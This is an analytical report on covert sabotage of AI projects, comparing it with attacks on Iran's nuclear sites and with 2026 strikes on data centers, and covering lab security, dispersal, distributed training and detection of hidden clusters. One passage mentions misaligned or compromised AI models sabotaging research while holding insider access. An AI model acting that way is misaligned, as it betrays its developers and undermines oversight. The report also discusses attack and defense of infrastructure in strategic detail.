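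Only some of these measures, namely vetting, signed code and hardware checks, work against both thieves and saboteurs. The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying out several terabytes of weights would take too long, but this does little against a saboteur, who wants to get something in. Natanz had no internet connection either, and Stuxnet still reached it. Shielding against stray radio signals also mainly protects secrets. Spare servers and old checkpoints help against sabotage, but every extra copy of the weights is another one a thief could find. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this difference by basing the choice of building rules on whether a developer is worried about theft alone or about sabotage too. A company could therefore score well on RAND's original scale and remain fairly easy to sabotage.

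### How far developers have got, and the price of going further

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) rates the security of frontier companies at roughly level 3, which would leave them exposed to attacks by states. It cites a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, then in limited release. The rating is an outside commentator's judgment, but it is close to the prediction in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) that the leading American developer would be slightly above level 3 in December 2026.

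A sabotaged developer could not reach level 5 quickly. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to it within six months of deciding to, but this depends on years of preparation. Shielded buildings take a long time to put up, and chipmakers need years to add security features to their designs. In a poll at a November 2024 security workshop, reported by Dean, 15 of 27 participants doubted that even a government effort with more than $100 billion could bring a whole frontier project to level 5 in under six months. Seventeen thought that no company would get there without legal pressure and government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to do it. A first attack might persuade a government to pay for this, but for some years the victim would have to rely on measures it can adopt quickly, such as restricting access and keeping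 more checkpoints.

Security on this scale also slows research. Under the draft standard, nobody may write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights, although researchers can still run quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the two highest levels could require developers to limit remote work, travel and communication, and to substantially restrict ordinary research practices. Developers would also have to use encrypted physical media for large transfers between enclaves, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Hardening of this kind may therefore prevent a developer from dispersing its training.

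The new rules could delay the project more than the attack did. If they cut its pace by 10 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, three years of work would take four months longer, about seven times the 17 days lost in the example of quiet corruption. Hardening also protects against theft and later attacks, so the money and time might still be well spent. But the added delay supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a saboteur gains from the target's precautions, and an attacker who counts only the damaged training run may underestimate the total delay.

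Automation could reduce this burden by leaving far fewer people to vet. Dean expects that as AI systems take over research, a leading American developer could cut the number of employees with access to its most important secrets from about 2,000 to 100. The AI systems would then have insider access themselves. Thiergart and colleagues list misaligned or compromised models that sabotage research among the threats, but their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at such models.

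### Whether better defenses invite open attack

Successful hardening may be less safe than it sounds. *Against racing to AGI* expects frontier projects to become better protected as the stakes rise, with developers using large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and AI-assisted surveillance making it harder for agents to get in. The paper warns that states trying to stop a rival's project would then be left with only the threat of missiles. In its example, a state mistakenly concludes that a particular data center is training its rival's most advanced model, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work, and fires on the data center at the risk of nuclear war.

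This would happen even with imperfect defenses if some rivals could no longer carry out sabotage, or could not do enough damage with it. *Against racing to AGI* observes that very few cyberattacks have had a great effect, even in wars involving states with strong hackers. If that is right, some states may already have few covert options against a well-run project. The paper also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, or which methods states would be willing to use.

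Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubt that sabotage is reliable, since a cyberattack may fail to stop the work and a developer can rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere. But they conclude that hardening may deter attackers altogether, because a state that lacks confidence in its own sabotage cannot threaten it convincingly. Strategists call this *deterrence by denial*. An attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its projects, commits to massive retaliation and keeps rivals guessing about its progress. They call this risky,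 though not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits.

The disagreement is about what a state would do once its sabotage stopped working. It will turn to missiles only if it fears the rival's success more than it fears war. Otherwise it may steal the model, speed up its own project, negotiate, or accept the situation. *Against racing to AGI* argues convincingly that hardening removes the less dangerous options, but much less convincingly that states would then use the most dangerous one. It also passes rather quickly over the options between hacking and missiles. At Natanz the saboteurs went from malware to explosives, which did more damage and were still deniable. An isolated network does not stop a bomb in the power supply, so a determined state may have a good deal left to try before it attacks openly.

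A reader defending MAIM in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that states could deliberately stay vulnerable to each other, for example by agreeing to keep their compute centralized. Rivals might conceivably accept this before anyone has attacked. A government that has just discovered sabotage in its training runs would be unlikely to, especially if it does not know who was responsible. Many of the defenses it would have to give up also keep out criminals and spies, so it would want them even if it trusted its main rival completely.

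*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines a hardened project under attack. In February 2027 China steals a model from the leading American company, and the president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, a fictional Chinese developer. By then 40 percent of China's AI compute is in a single development zone that has no outside connections and is strictly compartmentalized, and the attacks "fail to do serious, immediate damage". In August the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centers as a last resort.

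This story reflects what its writers find plausible and provides no evidence that isolation would work. Even within the story, the defenses do not hold for long. In the security supplement, Dean projects that American sabotage slows the Chinese project by 3 percent in April 2027, 10 percent in August and 40 percent in December, as American AI systems become far better at hacking than Chinese ones. The December figure relies on a poll of about ten people. He tentatively expects the advantage to pass to the defenders in 2028, which is roughly the starting point of *Against racing to AGI*.

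The scenario also differs from that paper on why attackers stop hiding. In the scenario, saboteurs start covertly because a hidden bug can delay a rival for weeks or months, and they become more blatant because relations are already so bad that secrecy hardly matters. China also doesn't wait for serious damage before it hardens, and starts centralizing and isolating its project in 2026 because it fears American cyberattacks. If real governments behave this way, later saboteurs will face defenses that their sabotage did not cause, and anyone who looks only at the order of events may wrongly attribute those defenses to the attack.

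## Moving, splitting and burying sites

Besides adding checkpoints, vetting and isolated networks, a target can change where it works by putting a plant under a mountain, dividing it among several sites or sending part of it abroad. Iran has kept important nuclear facilities underground since the 2000s. In 2026, after open attacks on data centers, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Russia began to consider putting computers underground too.

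### From a bomb at Natanz to a tunnel

On July 2, 2020, an explosion at Natanz wrecked the two-year-old, above-ground building where Iran assembled its centrifuges. Within days the New York Times quoted a Middle Eastern intelligence official who said that Israel had planted a bomb there. In August Iran's atomic energy organization called the explosion sabotage. In September the organization's head, Ali Akbar Salehi, announced that because of the sabotage Iran was building a larger and more modern replacement inside the nearby mountains.

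The site lies under a mountain that American analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, just over a mile from the enrichment plant. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso date the start of construction to late 2020 in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. Of Iran's underground sites, this one has the clearest link to covert sabotage. Iran had assembled centrifuges in a surface building, and within about two months of losing that building it decided to move the work underground.

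Almost five years after work began, the replacement was still unfinished. In images from September 2025, Albright and colleagues saw late-stage construction but no sign that Iran was enlarging the site or working faster. They thought it had not been operating in June. Work on one of the four tunnel entrances lagged, possibly because of unexpected geology, since water kept flowing out of it. Meanwhile, Iran had to make centrifuge parts elsewhere, including at a workshop in Karaj that saboteurs attacked in 2021. Albright and colleagues noted that if Iran installs new machinery in the mountain, it will have to check for tampering in anything it imports or buys from civilian firms.

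In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Bermudez (2026) found more construction at the mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time. It continued at a high rate even after June 17, when Iran signed a memorandum with the United States promising to keep its nuclear program as it was. But American bombers had attacked Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025, and a second war had begun in February 2026, so the surge is better evidence of how Iran responds to bombing than of how it responds to covert sabotage.

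Outsiders still do not know what the mountain is for. Iran has said since 2020 that it intends to do nuclear work there and now maintains that none is under way, but it has not let IAEA inspectors in. Albright and colleagues ask whether the plans include an enrichment plant. Bermudez could not confirm or refute claims that Iran has moved centrifuges into the tunnels, but doubts that it is enriching uranium there during so much construction.

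The depth is uncertain too. Common estimates put the halls 80 to 100 meters down, based on the heap of excavated rock, but Bermudez points out that a tunnel running upward or sideways produces the same heap as one running down. The heaviest American "bunker buster", a 30,000-pound bomb, can reportedly penetrate 60 meters before it explodes. Donald Trump said in late November that the United States would "definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain" if it resumed its attacks, though he added that it had seen no real activity there recently.

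That remark appears in Cook (2026), *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, which also describes new tunnels near Behjatabad, halfway between Natanz and Isfahan. Visible work began there in December 2025, and by November 24, 2026, the site had at least four active tunnel entrances. The Institute for Science and International Security will not rule out a nuclear purpose, while Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks the entrances look like those of Iranian missile bases. Until it is clear whether the site is nuclear, Behjatabad is poor evidence of how Iran's nuclear program responds to sabotage or other threats.

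### Fordow and the fear of bombing

Iran started building an underground enrichment plant long before it knew about Stuxnet. In September 2009, ten months before Ulasen announced the malware, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building the plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA that it had decided to build a reserve plant because of growing threats of military attack. It had an obvious motive to offer a respectable excuse for a plant it had kept secret, but the excuse is believable because burying a plant protects it from air strikes much better than from malware.

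The mountains south of Natanz also contain older tunnels. Albright and colleagues describe a complex from 2007 that lay dormant for more than a decade until Iran slowly reactivated it from about 2020. The 2020 explosion may have prompted the reactivation, but Iran already had the tunnels. Covert sabotage seems to have changed which activities Iran buried and when. Iran preferred to bury them because it feared air raids.

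A mountain would not have stopped the July 2020 attack that led Iran to dig there. If the saboteurs hid a bomb inside the building, they could in principle have hidden one inside a tunnel. A tunnel has fewer entrances to guard, though, and Iran has surrounded the mountain with a wall and begun a second fence behind it. In September 2025 Albright and colleagues thought these barriers would probably not stop well-prepared intruders unless Iran added lights, cameras and sensors. The main enrichment halls at Natanz are also underground, and saboteurs reached them with malware before 2010 and again, reportedly with explosives, in April 2021.

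Depth also failed to protect Fordow from bombing. The plant was reportedly at least 80 meters down, beyond the reach of any single bomb. In June 2025 American aircraft dropped 12 of the heaviest bombs above a ventilation shaft that led to the centrifuge hall. The bombs fell in pairs, the second into the crater of the first, so that the blast went deeper. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete pads beforehand. Bermudez infers from the precision of the attack that the planners knew a great deal about the plant and may have had its blueprints. If so, years of secret intelligence work made the open attack possible, and a target that buries a site also has to keep its floor plan secret.

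At Isfahan the Americans used a simpler method and collapsed the tunnel entrances with cruise missiles, which leaves the contents intact but out of use until someone digs them out. Iran seems to have learned from both attacks. By August 2025 it was covering the entrances of the 2007 tunnels with thick concrete slabs and soil.

### Data centers under attack in 2026

In March 2026, early in the second Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. According to Amazon, as Connor Martin reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes damaged the buildings, interrupted power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further harm. In September Amazon gave up trying to recover data that customers had stored only at two of the sites. By then most customers had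 resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

The UAE started to review its own plans soon after the first missiles and drones arrived. Reuters spoke to six people familiar with the review for a story that The Straits Times published on September 11 as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The country had intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. Four of the sources said it would now probably build a network of data centers around the country. Officials were considering putting some underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north and northeast of the mostly flat country. They also discussed interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling.

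This was still a plan, and Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision or what the plan would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. A government can more easily disperse what it has not yet built, and the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will stay on its original site with some added protection, even though Iran published a video in April showing where it is.

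Russia was hit harder. In October Ukraine began striking Russian data centers in response to Russian strikes on data centers in Kyiv. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), drones hit a site at Sasovo belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, on the night of October 7, another at Kaluga the next night, and a third at Vladimir on the night of October 10. These were half of the company's six data centers, and Russians across the country had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around. Ukraine later hit a data center that the bank Sberbank was building, and others belonging to the tax service.

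Later that month, Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centers. According to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026), they divide critical sites into three categories. The highest category covers sites where damage from an attack would disrupt the work of government for at least an hour, and the ministry wants any of these still under construction to be placed underground or in bunkers. Existing sites should be made harder to see from the air and surrounded by layers of defenses. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) reports that the defenses would include electronic jamming and physical reinforcement, and that the recommendations apply to all owners and operators.

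On October 26, Yandex announced that it had taken all three of its supercomputers out of their old locations and was setting them up at new ones. Two of the three had been in the same building at Sasovo. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it would now spread them over different sites. The dispersal was quick, with the announcement coming less than three weeks after the first attack. It was also unusually easy. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a source close to the company who explained that each machine works independently, so separating them breaks nothing.

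Yandex says that the attacks did not damage the machines, but before its announcement four computing specialists told the Russian science outlet T-invariant they were convinced that the company's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, and the specialists expected the fans to have sucked in soot, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board. Their reasoning about soot is sound, but they were judging from a distance, while Yandex had an interest in calming its customers. By moving the machines, the company showed only that it thought they were worth saving.

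Other Russian firms looked abroad. Hale (2026), in *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers*, reported the president's permission on November 4. Nine days later Udinmwen (2026), in *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers*, reported that the strikes had pushed Russian cloud servers to 90 percent of capacity and that companies were turning to Kazakhstan. But the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said he preferred underground sites, possibly in old coal mines, to relocation abroad, according to Trapnell's *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (2026). His ministry promised to draw up support for regional data centers, including subsidized loans, by the end of the year, according to Kommersant's *Минцифры предпочтет, чтобы дата-центры «уходили под землю», а не за границу* (2026).

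Most of the ambitious measures were still only proposals at the end of November.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russian nets against drones and shielding for outdoor equipment | Going up at some data centers |
| Yandex's supercomputers on separate sites | Moved in October; the company was setting them up again |
| Russian firms renting servers abroad | Allowed; firms reportedly interested in Kazakhstan |
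| Russian bunkers for strategic data centers | Recommended for sites under construction |
| New Russian data centers in Siberia and the far northeast | Government plan due by the end of the year |
| UAE campus divided into a network | Likely, according to officials and executives |
| UAE sites underground or inside mountains | Under consideration |

Two of Russia's measures were less a reaction to the Yandex strikes than they seem. In late August, six weeks before the attack on Sasovo, Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including from drones. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported at the start of September that some data centers were already shielding their outdoor equipment. Russian firms had considered moving data east of the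 Urals as early as 2023, after drones reached Moscow.

Putin's order for new data centers in the coal regions of Kemerovo and Yakutia came out of a trip to Vladivostok in September, which was also before the strikes. Russia already wanted more computing power for AI, electricity was scarce around Moscow, and both regions have plenty of coal and land. Trapnell nonetheless presents the order as a response to Ukraine's attacks, and they may well have made it more urgent.

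Cost may explain why so many of these proposals have not been carried out. Eldar Murtazin, a Russian technology analyst, estimates that a data center in a former mine would cost two to five times as much as one on the surface, partly because groundwater has to be pumped out. Even the milder recommendations could raise providers' prices by up to 10 percent.

### What carries over to covert sabotage

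These were open attacks in wartime, and the victims knew at once who had attacked them and how, so they chose nets, jammers and concrete, which protect against attack from the air. A developer whose training run has quietly gone wrong might not know whether to suspect malware, an employee or a faulty chip, and would have no reason to build a bunker, which does not help against any of them. The closest covert equivalent is a hidden bomb like the one at Natanz in 2020. Iran did respond to that by building inside a mountain, though this protects against a somewhat different danger from a hidden bomb.

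The physical facts of these attacks apply better to covert sabotage. Industry sources told Kommersant that replacing the equipment Yandex lost could take up to six months. A bomb planted by an agent would create the same shortage as one carried by a drone. Backups in other places saved most of Amazon's customers, and would do so whatever caused the damage. The lack of free servers in Russia would hamper any victim trying to move its work quickly.

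Dispersal probably works better against agents with explosives than it did against drones. Ukraine could expand its attacks from one Yandex site to three within four nights by sending more drones, but a saboteur needs separate access to each site. If an agent has a 30 percent chance of getting a bomb into any one of three data centers, and the attempts are independent, the chance of hitting all three is less than 3 percent. The chance of hitting at least one rises to about 66 percent, so the developer accepts more frequent partial damage in return for a lower risk of losing everything. The first bomb would also alert guards at the other sites. Dispersal protects less against malware, because sites that share software and a network can share an infection.

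Moving a site abroad can replace one attacker with another. Amazon's data centers in the Gulf were American computing power on foreign soil. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries looking for ways to harm a rival may take a growing interest in data centers. The host country's police and spies would also be closer to the machines than those of the owner's country.

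### How far AI compute can spread

A frontier developer that wants to disperse has to find electricity at every site. An Nvidia H100, which many developers used for training in 2023 and 2024, needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a cluster of 100,000 draws about 150 megawatts. The UAE's planned 5 gigawatts would supply more than 30 clusters of that size. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* says frontier data centers use hundreds of megawatts and large volumes of cooling water at fixed, known addresses.

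Splitting a project across sites makes it easier to power, since ten 100-megawatt connections are usually easier to obtain than a single one-gigawatt connection. Large developers have therefore begun to spread their training for commercial reasons. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on groups of chips in several data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,000 kilometers apart, to work on the same jobs. If one of these companies were sabotaged and then trained across more sites, the sabotage would not necessarily be the reason.

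The links between sites limit how finely a developer can divide its training, so it can use several large sites but not a thousand small ones. Chips that share one copy of a model exchange results many times in every training step, so they have to sit close together. Groups of chips that each hold a complete copy can be much farther apart, because each group works on different data and they only need to combine their adjustments to the model's numbers at the end of the step. Each site must therefore be big enough to hold a whole copy, which for the largest models takes hundreds or thousands of chips.

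If a model has a trillion parameters and the adjustment to each takes two bytes, a site has to send two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, every time the sites combine their work. If they do this after every training step and a step lasts ten seconds, the link must carry about 1.6 trillion bits a second in each direction. A single modern pair of optical fibers can carry that much, but few places have such a connection unused. Distance adds little delay, because light travels through 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five thousandths of a second.

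Developers can also let the sites combine their work less often. *DiLoCo* (2023), by Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a method in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups merge their results. With eight groups, the method produced models as good as conventionally trained ones with 500 times less communication. In the example above, merging every 500 steps would reduce traffic on the link to an average of 3.2 billion bits a second, which an ordinary commercial connection can carry. The 2023 models were tiny, with at most 400 million numbers. Charles and colleagues (2025), also at Google, tested the method on models of up to 10 billion and found that it continued to work well as size increased.

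Later projects have trained models across sites that were actually far apart. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 chips across three continents. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training text, this took about 6 × 10²² operations. That is roughly one six-hundredth of what the largest Llama 3 model took. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of two to five billion bits a second. These experiments are much smaller than frontier training runs, but distance does not seem to be a fundamental obstacle to larger ones. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) that a 10-gigawatt training run across about two dozen sites, linked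 by thousands of kilometers of fiber, was technically feasible.

Some of the work is even easier to split between sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scored results, and much of the computing goes into the attempts. Sites that just produce attempts need only receive an updated model now and then and send back text. In 2025, Prime Intellect used contributors' machines around the world to produce attempts for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Small experiments and separate projects on separate machines need no links between sites. Yandex could move its supercomputers apart because they ran separate projects.

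Whether a divided training run is harder to sabotage depends on its software. If all the sites must finish each step before any can continue, more sites mean more ways to stop the run. With ten sites and a 5 percent chance that any given one goes down in a month, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. Dividing the run helps only if the other nine sites can continue when one fails, as Meta's groups of chips can inside a single cluster. The developer then temporarily loses a tenth of its computing power instead of all of it. The average loss is the same as at a single site with the same 5 percent risk, but a total stoppage becomes extremely unlikely.

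If a saboteur quietly corrupts the training at one site, the corruption enters the shared model when the sites merge their work, and then reaches all the others. Merging every few hundred steps gives engineers a regular chance to compare the sites and reject an odd result, but they would have to build that check and know what an odd result looks like. Splitting the work across sites also increases the number of staff with access.

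Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires large transfers to go by physical media, which would make this kind of training very awkward. If the sites in the example merge every 500 steps, a courier would have to carry two terabytes from one to another every 83 minutes. A developer will probably want a single isolated cluster if it fears malware most, but several connected ones if it fears bombs more. After a first covert attack, the developer may not know which threat to fear more.

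### What a bunker leaves exposed

Data centers are much harder to bury than enrichment plants because they produce far more heat. Modern centrifuge plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours for each separative work unit. Enriching uranium to 90 percent for one bomb, using the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, requires about 5,400 units. Over a year, that averages about 30 kilowatts, or 300 if Iran's older machines are ten times less efficient. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 500 times the higher figure.

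Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the mountain. Removing 150 megawatts takes about 3.6 cubic meters of water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius, or more than 8,000 cubic meters of air a second if the air warms by 15. The governor of Kemerovo has suggested that old mines would provide natural cooling. Cool rock might be enough for a small installation, but a large cluster would soon warm it. Besides heavy power lines, a buried frontier data center would need big air shafts, or pipes to a river or to cooling towers on the surface.

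An attacker could target a bunker's power and cooling connections, as American bombers targeted Fordow's ventilation. Servers have to shut down within minutes without cooling, but the chips would survive, and a developer can usually replace pumps and transformers sooner than tens of thousands of advanced chips. A bunker is therefore better at preserving the investment than at keeping the project running. Russia's recommendations address this weakness by requiring protective structures to keep the cooling and power working as well as the server halls.

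Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state could not escape MAIM by building a bunker, because the project would remain vulnerable to insiders and hackers, rivals could sabotage it during construction, and they could threaten other things the state values. Iran's record supports the first two points, since saboteurs repeatedly reached the underground halls at Natanz. An AI project might do better than Iran did because it could isolate its network more strictly and need fewer people inside, but building underground would not help with either precaution.

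Underground construction is slow and hard to hide. Work on Pickaxe Mountain has gone on for about six years while foreign analysts have followed it in satellite images, and every truckload of equipment gives a saboteur another opportunity. For an AI project, the delay may be worse than the sabotage. If a developer expects to finish its most important work within two or three years, a bunker that takes five will be ready too late, and the developer would have to keep training on the surface in the meantime. A rival that sees the digging might also decide to act before the bunker is ready. A state that wants protection in time would have to start building before anyone attacks, as the fictional China of *AI 2027* does.

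Threatening other assets is a weaker answer because it turns MAIM into a threat of punishment. A state can threaten to wreck a rival's power grid unless the rival stops its AI project, but the threat works only if the rival knows who is making it, so the saboteur loses its deniability.

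## Hiding a program and shutting out inspectors

For six years, satellites have shown how much rock Iran is digging out of Pickaxe Mountain, but not what it plans to put inside. Inspectors could find out, but Iran has given them less and less access since February 2021. Sabotage during the same years clearly caused one part of this loss, a dispute over four cameras, but sanctions, diplomatic quarrels and open war explain most of the rest.

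### How Iran cut back inspections

On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had let IAEA inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. It also ended the extra monitoring it had accepted in the 2015 nuclear agreement. Inspectors could still check declared nuclear material, but they lost daily access to the enrichment plants and up-to-date information about the workshops that made centrifuges. A law of December 2020 required these steps unless Iran got relief from sanctions. Parliament passed it days after assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, so a covert attack helped to bring it about, but Iran demanded an end to sanctions in return for restoring access. Iran also left the agency's cameras running, which it would not have done if its main fear had been that they helped its enemies. It kept the recordings and offered to hand them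 over if sanctions ended.

Iran kept this arrangement after the attack on Natanz in April 2021 and extended it by a month in May. On June 23, a day before the extension ran out, saboteurs reportedly used a small drone to attack a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran first said it had foiled the attack and later blamed Israel. The attack destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there and badly damaged another. Iran took all four down and could not provide the storage medium from the destroyed one.

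In September Iran let inspectors service their cameras at other sites but not at Karaj. This is the best evidence that covert sabotage made Iran more secretive, because the sanctions and the quarrels with the West were the same for every site. Iranian officials said they were investigating whether the saboteurs had used the cameras, but the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, dismissed the idea. The officials' suspicion may have been sincere, but it also gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors away from Karaj, where it had reportedly resumed making parts without monitoring by late August. Iran agreed to new cameras in December, after the United States threatened to call a special meeting of the agency's board.

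In January 2022 Iran told the agency that it would make the parts at Isfahan instead, and by April it had also moved machines from Karaj to an underground hall at Natanz. Its atomic energy organization gave the attack as the reason. The sabotage led to dispersal and hardening, but to little lasting concealment. Iran told the agency where the work was going and let it install cameras there, though Iran still kept the recordings.

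Iran removed many cameras in June 2022 for a different reason. The agency's board was about to censure Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran began switching off equipment as the vote approached. The day after the vote, Grossi announced that Iran was removing 27 cameras. The timing suggests that Iran was responding to the vote, although covert attacks were continuing and drones had reportedly struck the Parchin military complex two weeks earlier, killing an engineer. The removal did lasting harm to outside knowledge of the program. The agency could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making, or whether it had uncounted ones that could equip a secret enrichment plant. In September 2023, after another diplomatic quarrel, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

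On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the agency within two weeks. In September Iran agreed on steps toward resuming inspections, but it abandoned the agreement after Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions. The bombing therefore explains why inspections stopped, and the sanctions help explain why they had not resumed before the second war made resuming them harder.

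### The position in November 2026

The IAEA still does not know where the Isfahan plant is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of November 13 in which the agency also admits that it does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex targeted in June 2025.

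The IAEA also cannot verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which it estimated at 440.9 kilograms in June 2025. That stock contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, by the agency's benchmark of 25 kilograms a bomb. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In the three months before the board met in November, the agency inspected only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

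Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It promises to resume its obligations once legal and actual conditions allow, but says the "root causes" of the situation must be addressed first. Open attack best explains this refusal, but Iran's wording is broad enough to include sanctions, and a government that wants concessions has a reason to withhold access until it gets them.

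### Inspections as a source of targets

Iran has some reason to fear inspectors. An attacker who wants to destroy a buried plant needs to know where its halls, shafts and entrances are. At Fordow the American bombers aimed at a ventilation shaft, and Bermudez suspects that their planners had blueprints. At Isfahan the agency is asking to see the plant's design plans. A saboteur needs finer detail than a bomber, such as the make of the control equipment, the suppliers of spare parts and the times when staff come and go, and inspectors see some of this too. Their reports also help an attacker judge what a previous operation achieved. Outside analysts used the agency's cascade counts to estimate Stuxnet's damage, and the attackers could read those counts too.

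Information from inspections can reach a country's adversaries even when no inspector is a spy. Reuters and the Associated Press had both seen the confidential report of November 13 by the day it went to member states, which include the United States and Israel. Iran had just written to the agency to stress confidentiality and to complain about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

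This fear fits Iran's conduct at Karaj in 2021 and since June 2025 much better than the cuts of February 2021, which Iran tied to sanctions, and June 2022, which it tied to a vote. Secrecy has probably not made Iran safer, either. Bombers attacked the Isfahan tunnels although no inspector had ever visited the new plant. A rival that cannot check a site may assume the worst about it, and in November 2026 Trump threatened Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran has never let inspectors in.

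### Finding a secret data center

An AI project has no inspectors to expel, so its rivals would have to rely on satellites, electricity records, chip sales, spies and leaks. How well these work depends mostly on the size of the data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the signs that data centers of different sizes give off. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

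| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, odd for so small a building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those at hospitals and supermarkets | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | No |

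Analysts look for cooling equipment because large AI data centers give off so much heat that some of this equipment has to be outdoors. Epoch AI also uses the number of cooling units and fans to estimate a site's power, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis and intelligence agencies may do better.

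Records of electricity use give a similar result. Unlike most buildings, a data center draws power steadily day and night, but so do cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137. Estimates of the number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide range from 335 to 1,325, few enough for an intelligence service to check. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. A determined state could also keep a large site off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100 chips.

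Chip sales are harder to hide because so few companies can make the best chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the chips, though it was never meant to include small sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the catalog's sources as news, satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and a secret project would avoid all of these except satellite images.

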